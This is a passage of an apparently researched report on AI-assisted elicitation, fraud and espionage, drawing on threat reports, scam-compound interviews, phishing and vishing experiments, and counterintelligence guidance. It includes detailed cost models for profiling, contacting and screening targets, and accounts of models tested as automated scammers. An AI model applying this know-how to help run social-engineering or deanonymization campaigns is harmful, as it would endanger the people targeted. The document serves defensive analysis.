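The bulletin, available in the United States as the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, describes how this works. Intelligence officers or their associates pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign-policy or defense analysts. They rank applicants by their likely access to secrets, based on their résumés. In an online interview, they may ask about government contacts or, if the applicant serves in the military, about the unit's activities and home base. The applicant then writes a trial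 report on a subject such as trade or the Indo-Pacific region. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information and typically moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Each report pays a few hundred to several thousand dollars.

The early steps are the closest to elicitation. An applicant who describes their unit's work believes the interviewer is assessing them for a job. Later, when the client asks for non-public information, the applicant knows what they are selling but doesn't know the buyer's identity. The change can be gradual. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) says that requests begin with a harmless topic and that people have often shared too much by the time they realize something is wrong.

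According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, the campaign involves thousands of advertisements, and recruiters who used to contact targets on LinkedIn increasingly wait for them to apply. Applicants identify themselves and send their career histories, which saves the recruiters much of the usual research. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely fabricated."

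The bulletin doesn't mention AI. A language model could easily write bland job advertisements and rank résumés, so the recruiters may well use one, but that is a guess. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, which adds advice to the joint text, still lists spelling and grammatical mistakes as typical of the fake advertisements. Either many recruiters don't use a model to check their English or the list is out of date.

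### Translating and drafting messages

The simplest documented use of AI is helping operators write to people in another language. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during office hours in mainland China. They posed as staff of three organizations, including a news outlet and a consultancy in Turkey called Visionary Advisory Group. Elsewhere, the users described these organizations as fronts for collecting intelligence.

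The users had ChatGPT write social media posts for the fronts and translate messages into English. Some of the messages appeared on X as replies to journalists and researchers, and others looked like private messages. OpenAI judged that they were meant to engage people and eventually extract information from them, which fits elicitation well. Other messages were much more direct. The group offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and translated offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI had too little evidence to say whether any of these approaches worked.

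OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a similar case, which OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook." Users who were probably in China drafted emails from Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, although they typed in the simplified characters used on the mainland. The emails invited state-level US officials and policy analysts working in business and finance to give paid consultations.

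These operators used much the same pretext as Daniel, the false consultant, but also relied on flattery and money. They told the model to say that the recipient's public-sector career made him or her ideal for the work. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that the model could tailor the email to that person's background. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied and could not confirm that the users had sent the emails.

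Fraud groups use models for translation too. In the same report, OpenAI describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers recovering money for earlier fraud victims. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, and sometimes asked it for replies in the style of a lawyer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes another Cambodian network, probably based in or near Poipet. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Users had ChatGPT write conversations as well as translate them, and some kept up long romantic exchanges under invented identities. Others posed as investment experts or police officers and produced images of forged passports and legal notices. The users' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

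### Researching a target

Government-backed groups also use models to decide whom to approach and what to say. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports several cases involving Google's own model, Gemini. UNC2970, Google's label for a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research defense and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Knowing what a job pays makes a fake recruiter more convincing. Google notes that such searches are hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research.

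Google could sometimes connect the research to an attack. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details, and soon afterward sent phishing messages to all the accounts. The connection was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that compiled information on individuals in Pakistan. Google did not see Temp.HEX attack those individuals, but the group later included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign.

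In another edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), Google reported requests for detailed organization charts and for large companies' relationships with outside firms. Someone interested in the naval radar could use such requests to find Ines's pump company. One user tried to identify the exact computer a prominent target owned and asked for photographs of the person using it.

Google links most of this research to phishing and hacking, but an elicitor preparing to approach someone would want much of the same information. A model can now quickly gather the parts that are public.

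### Inventing a persona

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, used Gemini to plan how to approach targets as well as to research them. APT42 gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to engage. Daniel's employers made the same kind of decision when they presented him as a consultant. APT42 also researched possible business partners to find a credible pretext, and used the model to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases. Google does not report how the targets responded.

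A persona can also draw on a real institution's reputation. In October, *UAT-11985* (Chen, 2026) described a campaign against people affiliated with Taiwanese research organizations. The attackers impersonated academic and policy institutions and used AI to help prepare invitations based on real public events. The campaign was phishing, since the attackers wanted access to Google accounts, but such an invitation would also be a good way to begin elicitation.

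Some operators want to maintain a false persona in live conversation. One of the "Silver Lining Playbook" users, a self-described novice programmer, asked ChatGPT how to install face-swapping software for video calls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who applied for remote technology jobs under false identities, in a pattern consistent with North Korean schemes. They automatically generated résumés with matching work histories and references, then used the model to answer interview questions in real time. An elicitor could use a model in the same way to ask questions.

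OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a false think tank that Russian operatives ran with help from ChatGPT. The operatives appeared to control this "Social Research Center" through a fabricated identity, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did research in good faith without knowing about the Russian connection.

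The aim was propaganda, and much of what the center published was the recruits' own work rather than AI-generated text. But an intelligence service could use the same arrangement to commission the trial reports that the Five Eyes agencies describe. It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the recruitment.

### Inside the scam compounds

The most detailed account of daily AI use is of romance-baiting, the fraud that Gressel and colleagues imitated in their experiment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 had more senior or specialized roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

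The fraud begins with elicitation. A Malaysian survivor told the researchers that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers also looked for lonely, unskeptical people and dropped those who had little money or kept expressing doubts. To the target, this could look like small talk with a friendly stranger who had texted the wrong number.

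In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13% handled the fake investments, money laundering, technology and management. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. Their abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labor in general, but data from one division can't support that. The split of tasks does seem typical, since interviewees from other operations also said that senior staff took over once a target was ready to invest.

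The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed after that said that they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said that workers reached it through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. They routinely used it for three tasks:

- They pasted in rough drafts and asked for a particular tone, such as that of a wealthy professional.
- They translated messages, which let them approach people in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.
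- They pasted in a target's messages and asked for a suitable reply.

With the last of these, the model handles much of the conversation, though a person still decides what to send. The target is already talking partly to a model, through a worker who copies and pastes.

The interviews are good evidence that ChatGPT was common in the places these 34 people knew, but they don't establish how common it was across the industry. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and several may have come from the same compounds. If the sample had been random, the unanimous answers would suggest that at most about 8% of such workers did not use ChatGPT.

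Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described more ambitious uses. Managers handed out collections of successful prompts, and some workers had models generate many versions of an opening message. In small trials, one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported a scam in which a model handled all the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. Insiders gave cost as the main reason. They also said managers kept the final stage for their most skilled people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The interviews ended in 2025, so automation may have gone further since.

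### When a chatbot meets the target

OpenAI's February report includes the clearest case of a chatbot talking to targets by itself. The operation, which OpenAI named "Date Bait," very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements for a dating and escort service linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging service Telegram.

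The chatbot played only a brief part, flirting a little and collecting a few preferences before passing the man along. On Telegram, some messages came from human operators using ChatGPT and others from automated software, and OpenAI does not say how much each wrote. Once a target trusted the "receptionist," a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim and the amount they hoped to take at the end.

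OpenAI estimates that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but bases this mainly on what the scammers typed. It describes the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot as unusual. It also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, so the chatbot may explain little of the operation's success.

For espionage, the nearest equivalent is what Google Threat Intelligence Group calls "rapport-building phishing," in which models help keep up a believable conversation until the victim trusts the sender enough to open something harmful. Google presents this as a general development. It does not say which groups have done it, or whether the models sent messages themselves or wrote them for a person to send. The APT42 case comes closest to a specific example, but Google's account covers only research, translation and the choice of persona.

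The table arranges the main cases roughly by how much AI did.

| Case | Largest reported role for AI | Evidence that targets responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes bulletin | None | Prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances |
| "VAGue Focus" | Translating messages and writing posts | None |
| "Silver Lining Playbook" | Drafting personalized emails | None |
| UNC2970 | Researching companies, jobs and salaries | Not reported |
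| APT42 | Suggesting a persona to suit the target | Not reported |
| Scam compounds | Drafting replies from the chat history | Accounts from insiders and victims |
| Poipet network | Generating conversations with targets | Scammers' own messages |
| "Date Bait" | Holding the first conversation alone | Scammers' own messages |

AI did more in the fraud cases than in the espionage cases. Fraud groups may be ahead in using AI because they need many conversations and can accept losing some targets. But the difference may also appear because fraud is easier for investigators to observe.

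### More efficient or newly capable

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that state-backed hackers and propagandists had become more productive but had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape." OpenAI reported the same month that AI-generated content did not seem to determine whether an operation succeeded, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it probably mattered more. Both companies sell the models in question and benefit from this conclusion, but their case studies support it.

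In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a shift to "industrial-scale application" of AI and described suspected Chinese hackers using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. The group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) in September. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarizes its findings as a growing use of AI to automate and scale attacks. The November edition (2026) is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an AI system built and ran an attack that stole thousands of logins in less than six hours.

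In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a group it connects to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers linked to the Russian state. The group used AI to automate much of its work, including phishing, and its targets included people connected to US foreign policy.

February's judgment therefore looks out of date for hacking, but less so for elicitation, because these newer cases involve stealing logins, breaking into systems and phishing. There still appears to be no published case in which a spy service used a model to draw secrets out of someone over a long conversation. The experiments suggest that current models could manage at least the friendly part of such a conversation, so the lack of published cases may reflect what operators have tried, or what investigators have caught, more than what models can do.

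Whether a model makes people more efficient or gives them a new capability also depends on who is using it. A large intelligence service already employs people who write good English, so a model mainly saves them time. A scam worker who speaks no Portuguese could once court a Brazilian only with clumsy translations, if at all. For that worker, fluent translation is close to a new capability, even though the fraud itself is not new.

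### What the companies cannot see

A company can monitor only its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the prompts. This can hide much of an operation from the company, as shown by Chinese "cyber special operations," which harass and discredit the government's critics. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

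OpenAI learned all this because the user asked ChatGPT to help edit the reports. Otherwise, the company might have known only about the refused request. The operations involved propaganda and intimidation, but a service that can run its own models for those purposes can also use them for elicitation. Some operators still choose American models. OpenAI says in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it can't tell why two groups of Chinese propagandists did so.

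Even operators who use a company's own service can be hard to track. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some buy anonymous access through intermediaries or register accounts automatically and keep replacing them. A long conversation with one target could then be spread across many accounts, none of which looks especially suspicious.

Fraud groups may have been easier for OpenAI to see, at least until recently. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which pushed them toward ChatGPT. That fear makes sense for an online service, but much less for a downloaded model running on the group's own machines. If the bosses realize this, OpenAI will see less of the groups' activity.

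The operators whom companies catch are probably also less careful than average. Some Cambodian scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI noted that using AI at every step probably made the false job applicants more efficient but also exposed more of their work. A well-trained intelligence officer would reveal less, so the published cases may understate what the best operators do.

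Successful elicitation is even harder to detect. The AI company may see a drafted message, but it won't see the reply unless the operator pastes it in. Fraud victims eventually notice that their money is gone, and some report it, but if Daniel had used a model to write to Ines, she might never have had a reason to report anything. The lack of reports doesn't show that such operations are common, either. Some intelligence services may have tried using models this way and found them unhelpful, and no AI company would know that.

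Security agencies have some evidence that the companies lack. They know of people who passed information to false recruiters, because some have been prosecuted or have lost their jobs and clearances. But the Five Eyes bulletin doesn't say whether the recruiters used a model to write the advertisements or suggest interview questions. To find out, investigators would have to match a recruiter's messages with an account at an AI company. Companies already share some leads of this kind with each other, as WhatsApp did when it gave OpenAI a tip about the Poipet network.

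## What automation does to cost and reach

A language model can write to a thousand engineers as easily as to one, but an elicitor also has to find people who know something, make contact, keep them talking, draw out the particular fact and check it. Models have made the research and the talking very cheap. Believable accounts, skilled people for the last step and reliable checks are still expensive, and they now largely determine how many people an operation can reach. Most of the measured costs come from research on fraud and phishing, where success is easy to count.

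### Herley's formula for attacker profit

Every attacker wastes effort on people who yield nothing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a sorting problem. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the attacker's expected profit as:

N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

- N is the number of people in the pool, such as everyone on a list or everyone who receives a mass email.
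- d is the share of them worth pursuing.
- t is the share of these good prospects whom the attacker pursues.
- f is the share of bad prospects whom the attacker pursues by mistake.
- G is the gain from a good prospect, after expenses.
- C is the cost of a conversation wasted on a bad one.

Suppose a fraud group has a list of 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 of them would eventually lose $2,000 to it. The list holds 100 good prospects and 99,900 bad ones. A strict filter selects 20% of the good prospects and 0.1% of the bad ones, while a loose filter selects 90% and 10%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the group pursues everyone.

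| | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good prospects pursued | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Bad prospects pursued | 100 | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $50 | $35,000 | −$319,500 | −$4,795,000 |
| Profit if it costs $0.50 | $39,950 | $175,000 | $150,050 |
| Profit if it costs $0.02 | $40,000 | $179,800 | $198,000 |

The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. When a wasted conversation costs $50, one success pays for 40 of them, and the group can't afford to be wrong often. When it costs 50 cents, one success pays for 4,000. The list has 999 bad prospects for every good one, so at that price the group would make money even by choosing people at random. The loose filter becomes more profitable than the strict one once a wasted conversation costs less than about $14.

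Cheap conversation matters most when good prospects are rare. If only one person in 10,000 were worth pursuing, the strict filter would lose about $1,000 at the old price of $50, so the group would probably give up. At 50 cents, the loose filter would still earn $13,000. Herley calculated that, with costs unchanged, a tenfold drop in the share of good prospects can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold. Cheaper conversation eases the same difficulty for an elicitor looking for the few people who know about a particular delay.

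The formula also explains why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, which is the question in Herley's title. A far-fetched story about West African riches puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people likely to pay. A scammer whose replies cost almost nothing has less need to put off skeptical people. He can tell a more plausible story, attract more of them and let a model talk to everyone who responds. If scammers do this, an absurd opening message will become a less useful warning sign.

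Herley argues more generally, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), that profit-seeking attackers need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of targets or an efficient way to find good targets. Models help with both. But the formula leaves out two things that matter here: the cost of sorting people, and any change in the cost of a wasted conversation as the attacker contacts more people.

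### Finding targets

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed themselves doing the work by hand for four targets. They averaged 23 minutes to research each person and another 10 to write a personalized email. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. It produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases, found the right person but little information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%.

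Of the people who got the tool's emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for an email written by human experts. This is weak evidence that the tool can match experts, because each group had only about 25 people and the experts sent everyone in theirs the same message. The participants had also told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made them easier to find.

Later tools find more about each person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a program only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had consented. For less than $3 a person, the version using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts, 93% of them correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. The program found more and cost less, but it took about 21 minutes per person, compared with about 18 for the experts. A version using GPT-4o took only five minutes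 and found 70 facts, but it refused to profile 30% of the people.

Chen and colleagues chose academics because they leave a rich public record. Ines probably has less of one, so social media may be a better source for someone like her. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) profiled 14 people from their public accounts for 14 to 18 cents each. Their program also did better than chance at predicting how each person would rank several personalized approaches. Daniel could use such a prediction to decide whether to open with boats or with late projects, although ranking approaches in a study is very different from answering a stranger.

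Suppose Ines also complains about work on a forum under a made-up name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify such people. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link their real profiles are not trying hard to hide, so the success rate would be lower for most pseudonymous users.

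The same researchers tried the agent on partly redacted transcripts of scientists telling an AI interviewer how they used AI in their work. The researchers judged that it identified nine of the 33 scientists. An elicitor who chats with anonymous users could therefore learn who some of them are without asking. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues, and that models mainly reduce the cost of following them up.

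These small prices add up when an attacker has to sort a large pool. Profiling all 100,000 people in the worked example at $3 each would cost $300,000, more than all the good prospects together are worth. At 16 cents each, it would cost $16,000. If each wasted conversation cost 50 cents, the loose filter would then earn $159,000, only slightly more than pursuing everyone. If each cost two cents, pursuing everyone would be clearly better. Detailed research therefore makes most sense for short lists of valuable people. If 400 engineers worked for the naval radar's suppliers, a foreign service could profile them all for about $1,200.

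Knowledge that nobody has put online remains scarce. A profile can show that Ines works on cooling pumps and that she sails. The service chose her because her delivery dates change when the radar's do, which a profile is less likely to show.

### First contact and credible accounts

Writing the first message costs almost nothing, but getting it delivered and believed costs more. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price of writing a phishing email personalized from the target's public posts at under one cent, even in its most expensive setting.

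The extra cost is small for email. Spam filters block domains that send too much email, so Heiding and colleagues assumed that an attacker would buy a new domain, for about $1, after every 100 messages. Social media accounts cost more. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam groups often set up profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. Platforms also use rate limits, behavioral analysis and bans against automated activity, as Casoria and Romano describe.

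Reach may not grow as fast as the cost of conversation falls, mainly because mass contact gives platforms more activity to notice. To see how much this could matter in the worked example, suppose an account costs $80 and the group approaches only the people its filter selects. The next table shows the group's profit depending on how many approaches each account makes before the platform closes it, ignoring the few cents the model costs.

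| Approaches per account | Cost of each | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | $0.50 | $39,950 | $175,000 | $150,050 |
| 16 | $5 | $39,500 | $130,000 | −$299,500 |
| 4 | $20 | $38,000 | −$19,800 | −$1,798,000 |

Closing accounts quickly would make indiscriminate contact unworkable but would hardly affect a group that chooses its targets carefully, so it would protect the general public better than it would protect Ines. None of these researchers measured how much sooner accounts are closed as message volume rises, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality.

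An account also needs a believable history. A model can invent a ten-year career in seconds, but it can't give a new account ten years of posts and acquaintances. Connections matter even for research, because LinkedIn shows less of a profile to people outside the owner's network. A well-connected account lets an elicitor see more and seem more trustworthy, so such accounts are worth stealing or building up slowly.

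Intelligence services must also consider the cost of being reported. If one in a hundred approaches to the wrong person leads to a report, and a report ruins an operation worth $1 million, each such approach costs an average of $10,000, whether a person or a machine writes the messages. Saving $50 on the conversation then makes no difference to whom the service should approach. A service that uses disposable personas and doesn't mind exposure is in a position closer to that of a fraud group.

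### The price of a text conversation

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a common scam, in which the seller offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Each model also played the buyers, who ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually within three or four turns.

The charges for both sides came to $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the cheaper models. With Claude Opus 5.5, which got buyers to pay much less often, it cost about 13 cents per payment, or roughly 3 cents per conversation. The success rate is little evidence of how real people would respond, because Squire's buyers were programs instructed to want the furniture. But the prices are real, and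 they are far below the 50 cents in the worked example.

Building trust over a week would cost more. At Squire's prices, a conversation a hundred times as long would cost between about 40 cents and $3. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because the model has to reread notes and earlier messages before each reply. An elicitor could still afford this for hundreds of targets, though perhaps not for 100,000.

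Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for models, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates but plausible. A compound that already houses and guards its workers pays almost nothing extra when one of them takes on another conversation, whereas an AI company charges for every message. The workers also keep dozens of chats going at once, which lowers the cost per chat.

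The cost advantage of forced labor looks weaker for a group that is starting up or has just lost a building to a police raid. To use forced labor, the group would have to recruit workers, hold them captive and secure protection from local officials. If it relied on models instead, it would need far fewer people and could operate from anywhere. The insiders also gave no figures to compare with Squire's. Forced labor may still be cheaper for existing compounds, but this probably won't keep others from automating.

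Intelligence services pay trained officers who speak the target's language, and such people are hard to find. Models therefore probably save an intelligence service more per conversation than they save a scam compound, but conversation is a smaller share of an intelligence operation's cost.

### Parallel conversations and more languages

A model's replies don't become more careless when it talks to many people at once. The operator has to pay for each conversation and keep the records separate, but doesn't need a large, patient staff.

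A program that runs many conversations from one set of instructions also repeats the same mistakes across them. If Daniel gets a technical term wrong, only Ines may notice, whereas a program would show the same error to every engineer it contacts. Two colleagues who compare messages might find that different strangers have told them nearly identical stories about late projects. Operators can vary the personas, but this takes more work, and each new persona needs its own account.

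Language used to limit reach in a similar way. A group that wanted to approach people in Finland needed someone who could write convincing Finnish, and there might have been too few likely targets to justify the expense. Now a single model can write in dozens of languages, including Finnish good enough to pass Segersven and Henttonen's test.

In Herley's formula, adding a language increases N, the size of the pool. That multiplies profits and losses alike, so it helps only an operation that already makes money on average. Adding a language probably matters most for small language communities, which have had some protection because few foreign criminals could write to them fluently. People there may also have had less practice at recognizing a well-written approach.

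However, a model may write perfect Portuguese and still lack local knowledge, such as which trade fair a Brazilian pump engineer would attend. Squire tested only English, so there is little evidence on how well the whole method works in other languages.

### Automated voice calls

Phone fraud used to need a human caller for every conversation. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system to replace the caller. Software turned the other person's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote a reply, and a synthetic voice read it aloud.

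The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant had a sheet of company information, some of it confidential, and took three calls. They didn't know that the callers were machines or which call was malicious. In two calls, the system asked only for public information, for example as a courier who needed the address. In the other, it posed as a business partner, an IT specialist or a personnel officer and tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number.

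The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the one before. In total, 124 people (52%) gave away the confidential item. The last column of the table shows the average cost of a malicious call, about 39 cents, divided by the share of calls that succeeded.

| Instructions to participants | Disclosed the item, out of 60 | Cost per success |
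| --- | --- | --- |
| Be professional | 46 (77%) | $0.50 |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | $0.66 |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 (38%) | $1.00 |
| The same, plus news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 20 (33%) | $1.16 |

Warnings more than halved the success rate and more than doubled the cost of each success. But that cost was still only $1.16, which would hardly deter anyone who could sell a working password. The main benefit of warnings is that fewer people disclose anything.

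Synthetic speech accounted for about 28 of the 39 cents. The paper's token counts suggest that it overstates the cost of the language model, so the true total was probably nearer 35 cents. Either way, the cost of a call depends mainly on the price of synthetic speech.

The calls could succeed without sounding perfectly human. After learning the truth, 82% of participants said they had recognized an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. By that count, at least 81 people both recognized the AI and disclosed the confidential item, although some may have recognized it only in a later call. Hindsight probably inflated the 82%, but some people seem willing to help a caller they suspect is a machine, perhaps because many companies now use them.

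The experiment is better evidence about cost than about how real employees would behave, because the secrets were fictional and a paid volunteer has less to lose than a secretary who could be fired. All the calls were in English. Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system did better or worse than a practiced fraudster would have.

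Most of these calls were also not strictly elicitation, because the secretary knew the caller wanted a password. The harmless-sounding calls came closer to elicitation. Many participants readily told the supposed courier the company's address and opening hours, and some told a potential partner its annual revenue. The sheet listed these facts as public, but an elicitor could collect equally dull details that are not public.

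### The last step

Herley observed that few programs produce cash and that the final stage of many attacks takes effort for each target. This is still largely true of romance-baiting, in which senior staff handle the fake investment. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that stolen funds often pass through the bank accounts of people recruited through job offers or romance scams. These people are also targets, and someone has to find and persuade each one.

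Cheap automated conversations can still save money when the last step is expensive, if they also screen out enough bad prospects. In the worked example, the loose filter lets through 9,990 bad prospects. If a model's conversations eliminate 99% of them, only about 100 reach the specialist. At $50 each, they waste $5,000 of the specialist's time, a small part of the $175,000 profit. If the conversations eliminate only half, the waste comes to about $250,000 and the operation loses money. Profit depends on how well a model can judge who is worth a specialist's time, which none of the experiments measured.

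Defenders can make that judgment harder by adding false victims to the pool. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system in which language models pose as victims and answer real scammers. The data covered 2,638 exchanges and 18,797 messages, or about seven per exchange. Such conversations waste a human scammer's working hours, but when a model runs the scam, they cost the scammer only pennies unless the false victim gets as far as the specialist. They may do more good by revealing the payment accounts, which are harder to replace than a chatbot.

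The last step in elicitation may be a single well-timed remark. Daniel has to notice that Ines has mentioned the unshipped batch, realize what it could mean for the radar and ask something small enough not to alarm her. The chatbots in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues collected many personal details but far fewer of the particular kind they were meant to collect. Current models are stronger, but recognizing a valuable aside still requires knowing what information the elicitor's employers have and what they lack. An employer might not want to put that in a system prompt, especially on a foreign company's servers.

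If the service wants to recruit Ines, someone will probably have to meet her eventually. That person must judge whether she is sincere or working with her own country's security service, and may risk arrest. Automation can increase the number of candidates without increasing the number of officers able to handle these meetings.

### Checking what was learned

An elicitor who learns a delivery date cannot test it as directly as a thief can test a password by logging in, or as a fraud group can confirm its success when the money arrives. Ines may have misremembered the date, repeated a rumor or lied. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the chatbots that collected the most information also drew the most false answers, so collecting more can mean more checking.

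Reviewing thousands of conversations has the same problem that Herley described for choosing victims. Suppose an elicitor's programs hold 10,000 conversations and only 10 contain something valuable. A model that reviews the transcripts flags nine of those 10, but also 2% of the rest. An analyst then has about 209 transcripts to check, of which about 200 are worthless. At half an hour each, this would take more than 100 hours. Ten times as many conversations would need ten times as many analysts, unless the model became more accurate.

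Models can help check information by comparing a claim with public records and pointing out contradictions, and an elicitor can compare reports from several targets. But a model that identified the wrong person at the start may collect consistent, well-sourced facts about that person. This happened in 4% of cases in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, which would mean 4,000 people in a pool of 100,000.

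The researchers relied on people to check results. Chen and colleagues had people review every fact their program found. Lermen and colleagues compared the interview transcripts with the scientists' academic profiles by hand and still could not be certain that all nine matches were right. Both teams were working with public information. To confirm the date of an unannounced delivery, Daniel's employers would need a second source inside the shipyard or the pump company, and finding one could take as long as finding Ines.

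## What counterintelligence training teaches and what still works

Ines, the pump engineer, could have kept her delivery date from Daniel without working out who he was. She only had to know that the date was worth protecting and have a polite way to avoid giving it. Most official advice to employees relies on these two things, so much of it should also work against language models. But experiments on whether employees follow the advice have had mostly discouraging results.

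### Knowing what to protect and noticing the steering

The FBI's introductory brochure *Elicitation Techniques* first advises employees to know what information they may not share and to be wary of people who seek it. This includes personal details about employees, their relatives and their colleagues.

Employees can't guard a fact if nobody has told them it matters. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), tells employers to make clear which job-related information is sensitive and to leave no "gray areas." Ines's employer may never have done this. The FBI warns that elicitors question outsiders, such as vendors and relatives, who know something about an organization but may not realize what to keep quiet. The radar company has probably briefed its own engineers but may not have thought of the people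 who make its pumps.

Employees also learn to notice when someone is steering a conversation. In one pattern the FBI describes, the conversation starts with the economy, narrows to government spending and then to defense cuts, and arrives at the employee's own program. A good elicitor then widens the subject again. Another technique is to repeat a key phrase from the employee's last remark, which invites more detail. Friends do these things too, so a single instance doesn't prove much. A more useful sign for Ines would be that the conversation keeps returning to a subject she didn't choose.

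### Three deflections in one conversation

Suppose Daniel remarks at the conference bar that the shipyard must be chasing Ines for its pumps. She answers that her company posts its contract news on its website. This is the simplest deflection because it gives him only what he could already read.

He laughs and asks whether the next batch will go out before the summer. "Why do you ask?" says Ines. Now he has to give a reason, and a market survey of cooling equipment hardly needs one customer's delivery date. He mutters something about lead times, then says he had heard everything shipped in April. "I'd have to clear that with our security office," she says. "Are you racing in the regatta?" She has declined to answer and changed the subject, and the evening stays pleasant.

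All three replies come from the FBI's list, which also includes ignoring a question, giving a bland answer, claiming not to know, and saying outright that one can't discuss the matter. DCSA adds taking control of the conversation and casually asking for a photograph with the other person.

Ines's last reply is the most important, because Daniel's remark about April was deliberately false and she neither corrected nor confirmed it. She has to answer the same way when he is right. If she corrects his wrong guesses and deflects only the correct ones, he can learn the date from her deflections.

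Both agencies recommend vague answers, but bracketing works by collecting them. A vague answer is safe only if Ines could give it whatever the facts were, as with "it varies from order to order."

### Reporting the contact

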